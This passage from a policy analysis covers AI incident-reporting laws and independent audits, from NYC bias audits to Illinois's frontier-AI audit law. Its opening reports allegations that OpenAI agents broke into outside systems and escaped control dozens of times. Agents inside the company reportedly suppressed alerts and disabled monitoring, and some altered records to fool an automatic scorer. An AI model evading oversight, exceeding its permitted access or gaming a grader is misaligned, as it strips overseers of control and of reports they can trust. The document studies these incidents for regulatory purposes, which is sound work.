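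To show a continuing danger, the state cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

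The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of what was counted or a total to compare it with. The Hugging Face attack might count as one loss of control or as 700, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in its experiments that week. If each of the 80 was a separate event in which agents reached systems outside the company, the number is alarming even without a rate. If most were agents that briefly exceeded a permission inside a sealed test, it is weaker evidence of danger to the public. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, which would clear up much of this uncertainty.

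The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. Like Florida, it makes its allegations on information and belief and still has to prove them.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The point about other laboratories doesn't rebut the deception claim, which concerns OpenAI's own promises. It may help the state, because a problem every laboratory had identified was easier to foresee.

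### Duties to report incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, but according to Goyal and colleagues the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, that law has required developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
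- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risks by their possible scale, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

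The first three categories don't fit a break-in that injured nobody and caused limited damage. The fourth might, because some agents altered their records and the test measured hacking, not deception. But METR found that the deception was aimed at an automatic scorer rather than people, and OpenAI could argue that the attack did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, so an authority may never hear about a borderline case.

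New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter deadline, but after amendments its definition closely follows California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | AI companies in general |
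| What they must report | The four kinds of incident above | Much the same | Early warnings of breaches, hacks, attempts to defeat safeguards and other problems |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None announced |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None announced |

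The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force set up after AI executives signed an accord with the president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, would probably fall outside both state laws. The task force therefore seems interested in a wider range of incidents than the states are, but its warning is not law. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build the reporting system. The task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting, on 15 October.

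Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and also helps lead the task force. Companies may hesitate to report an incident candidly to the task force while the FTC is demanding their incident records in its own investigation. Clear rules on what the two bodies can share with each other would help.

None of the three was written to address consumer harm. A chatbot that helps a teenager plan a suicide may be working much as its developer intended, so the company would probably not have lost control of it in the sense the state laws use. An agent that empties a customer's bank account would also fall outside them unless the harm were part of something far larger. Under SB 53, the public cannot request the incident reports, but the state's emergency office can share them with other agencies.

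The rules for cars are easier to apply because they depend on observable facts. Cruise had to report its crash because a driverless system was operating and a person was hurt, whatever the company thought about the cause. A consumer authority could similarly ask AI companies to report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, spends a customer's money without approval, or features in a complaint about a death or serious injury. Like NHTSA, it would receive many reports of incidents that turn out not to be the product's fault, and it would need staff to sort them.

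### From one incident to ordinary use

A single escape is enough to disprove a promise that agents never leave the test environment. To estimate how often customers will have a similar problem, investigators must also know how closely the conditions of the incident resemble ordinary use.

The conditions of the Hugging Face attack were unusual. Most of the agents ran on a model the public could not buy, many had impossible tasks, and some had enough computing power to continue for days. The agents using GPT-5.6 Sol are more relevant to customers, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally limit the model's use for hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not test this.

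The attack is still a good reason to test the consumer product, because customers also give agents impossible tasks, such as booking a seat on a sold-out train. Investigators could give the agent a few hundred such tasks with the normal filters on, then count how often it reports that it can't finish and how often it breaks a rule to get a result.

The Cruise crash happened during ordinary use on a public road, but it also depended on a rare collision caused by somebody else. Cruise estimated in its recall that, without the software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of such a crash in that distance was between about 5% and 40%, so having no such crash would have been weak evidence that the fault did not exist.

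## Audits required by law and the independence of auditors

New York City, the EU and Illinois require some companies to hire an independent auditor every year, even if no one has complained and there has been no incident to investigate. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, but outsiders have already examined how the other two regimes work.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The employer, or the company that sells the tool, hires and pays the auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according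 to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selected, then divides each share by that of the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

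impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with that law but may still be breaking discrimination law.

If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.03 / 0.07, or about 0.43.

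Few employers have published an audit. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports by November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. But more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, and this software often screens candidates automatically.

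Many employers with no public audit may be acting legally. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether the rules cover their tool, and an employer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that they don't. Outsiders who find no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it, which is the problem *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after.

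The published audits are often weak evidence too. An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and some auditors used scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so with enough invented applicants every group's ratio will be close to 1, however biased the tool is.

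Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose 50 more people in the earlier example had applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would fall to 40 / 150, or about 27%, and the impact ratio to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, women would have done better than men. When the researchers applied these worst cases to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was still 28% when they assumed the unidentified applicants were split among the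 groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

The law has made some disparities public. Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. But 62% of the audits didn't identify the job, so a rejected applicant would have trouble using the figures.

### The State Comptroller's review

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, DLA Piper reports.

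Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and carried out about a fifth of those that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The 17 are possible violations, not companies, and the city has declined to investigate all of them fully. Even if only a third proved real, the city would have missed most of the real violations.

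The comparison also leaves out the employers most likely to be breaking the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither the city nor the state has a violation rate for companies that published no audit.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those companies. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software the employer never told them about.

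The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt also report that staff had made little use of the city's own technology office, so a lack of expertise does not fully explain the failure.

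### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company meets each of its duties under the Act and gives a positive or negative opinion, with recommendations where needed. The company then has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommendations. The law firm Cooley (2026) cites these audits as a precedent for auditing AI developers.

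To keep auditors independent, the Act bars them from selling other services related to the subject of the audit to the same company in the 12 months before or after the audit. They also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result.

The companies published their first audit reports in late 2024, and critics, including contributors to the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, soon objected to the criteria and the evidence. The Act requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children but doesn't define those words, so auditors often relied on the company's own definitions and benchmarks. For example, a platform might define a "timely" response to a report of abuse as one within seven days. An auditor could then confirm that the platform usually meets this target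 without assessing whether a week is quick enough when an adult is threatening a child.

Auditors also described much of their evidence in general terms, such as interviews with staff or inspection of a policy, so readers couldn't judge whether it justified the auditors' opinions. They gave no opinion on some duties that the European Commission was already investigating, although these might have been the duties on which readers most wanted an independent view.

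New York gives auditors an exact formula but sets no result for them to enforce. In the EU, auditors have to enforce a result, but there is no agreed way to measure it. An audit of a chatbot would need both a required result and a set way to measure it. For example, a regulator could require the chatbot to direct at least 99% of suicidal teenagers to help and specify how the auditor must choose and score the conversations.

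### Illinois's audits of AI developers

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to five in the Senate and 110 to none in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

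From January 2028, the law will require a yearly audit of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main provisions come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

| Subject | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models |
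| Money | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result |
| Access | All materials the audit reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents; the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking |
| Report | Whether the developer has substantially complied, any important departures, an assessment of its internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest |
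| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The auditor will mainly check whether the developer followed its own safety plan. The law lists ten subjects the plan must cover, but the developer decides what level of danger calls for a safeguard and what the safeguard should be. A developer with a modest plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. Requiring developers to follow their plans is still useful, because a developer faces penalties if it violates its plan or makes materially misleading statements about following it.

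The plan must also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. An auditor could therefore examine the kind of safeguard that METR had to leave out of its investigation at OpenAI.

The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, but the law doesn't require auditors to be licensed or penalise them for doing the audit badly. The attorney general normally receives the same redacted report as the public, which may omit trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. Investigators would probably need a subpoena to see the auditor's full findings. Cooley warns companies that the reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives companies a reason to redact heavily and involve lawyers early.

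The larger gap for ordinary consumers is that the audit concerns a safety plan for catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by the scale of a single incident, nearly as California's SB 53 does. Harm from a chatbot that gives many teenagers dangerous advice, one at a time, would not qualify. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required large chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children, but SB 315 doesn't include that duty.

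### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An Illinois auditor will have to judge documents that a developer wrote about itself. METR has already done similar work for Anthropic, which publishes reports on the catastrophic risks its models might pose.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated the review to reflect planned changes to the report and expected the public version to include similar changes (METR, 2026). The review may therefore have improved the report's wording, which would not in itself make the models safer.

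Anthropic's 186-page August report covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to their training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

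METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Consumer law makes a similar distinction when it requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. If Anthropic told customers that its safeguards kept the risk low, a reviewer who thought the risk was low for another reason would not have confirmed the claim.

METR also saw unpublished examples, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving the Illinois attorney general the full audit reports.

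METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about catastrophes, so parents can't use its verdict to judge whether Claude is suitable for a teenager. Anthropic also cooperated voluntarily, and companies with weaker evidence may refuse.

### The problem of the paying client

New York City, the EU and Illinois all let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even where rules ban fees that depend on the audit's result. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor in New York who "passed" tools even when data on most applicants were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

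The FTC encountered this problem with Facebook. A 2012 consent order required the company to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During those years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on many users without their permission. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also gained the power to approve and remove the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

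The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects their reports comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that instead assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

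The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors. The experiment also depended on inspectors being able to measure the smoke again. A regulator can similarly repeat a test of how often a chatbot recommends a crisis line, but can't easily check an auditor's opinion that a company's safety culture is sound.

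### Assurance levels and accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out any important deception by the company, but the researchers say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and, in the near term, the second for the leading developers.

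A published level would help customers understand a company's claim that its AI is "independently audited". It would do little to reduce auditors' incentive to be lenient, since a company could still choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The researchers therefore also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts, and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Many of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a law requiring audits. However, they also propose a body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

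Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, but an AI equivalent could be much smaller because the board oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia is studying a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026).

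Licensing should keep out auditors who use random numbers, but only if the licensing body knows what a competent audit looks like. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. If the government issues licences too early, it may approve firms that are good at paperwork and shut out small research groups that know the models better.

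Staff are likely to be scarcer than money. Suppose ten developers each need an audit that takes ten specialists six months, for a total of 50 person-years. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, the audits would cost $20 million, which is less than 0.4% of the developers' combined revenue if each earns over $500 million. But most people who could do the work can also earn a high salary at one of the ten developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and continuous monitoring would need more staff.

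### A clearinghouse or a government laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers would no longer choose their own. This comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The clearinghouse would also help new audit firms enter the market, because they wouldn't have to persuade a developer to hire them.

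The weak point is that developers would choose whether to take part and pay the fees. A company with something to hide could stay out, and the clearinghouse might become lenient to keep the companies that pay for it. Congress could solve this by making participation compulsory. Political pressure would be harder to remove. The proposal notes that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies, and a clearinghouse under government oversight might face pressure to assign lenient auditors to favoured companies.

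A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), relies on government-funded laboratories. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would carry out the assessment, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

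These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. The proposal concedes that another layer of review would take time and resources, but considers the burden manageable. But the centres depend on the government, which buys AI systems and wants American companies to lead. Consumers would also learn nothing from the classified work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president in September to publish the framework for these reviews, arguing that the process should be transparent. Some details of how a model helps with cyberattacks should stay secret, but that is no reason to classify a test of whether a chatbot gives children harmful advice.

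### The White House accord and self-regulation

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control over advanced models: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

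The board committee is a useful addition because an auditor who reports to the manager responsible for a failed safeguard may never reach the people who could overrule that manager. Committee members who have received a report also can't easily claim ignorance of it, and investigators know which committee's minutes to request.

But the accord creates no legal duty to do any of this. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of putting its measures into law.

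Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also let the companies establish a self-regulatory organisation to write the standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. The authority charges its members fees, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

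AI companies have the money and experts to set up a self-regulatory body quickly, and they could update its standards faster than Congress amends a law. But they would also be writing the rules for their own audits. Six competing companies might agree on a standard that all of them already meet, or one that smaller rivals can't afford. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers, avoids some of these problems because brokers generally can't deal with the public without joining, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. An AI body without similar legal backing could expel a company but couldn't stop it from selling its chatbot.

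If a company tells customers that an external auditor checks its safeguards and no such audit takes place, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive, even if the audit was voluntary. It has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy codes. The FTC could ask each signatory for its auditor's contract, the instructions it gave the auditor and the reports that reached its board.
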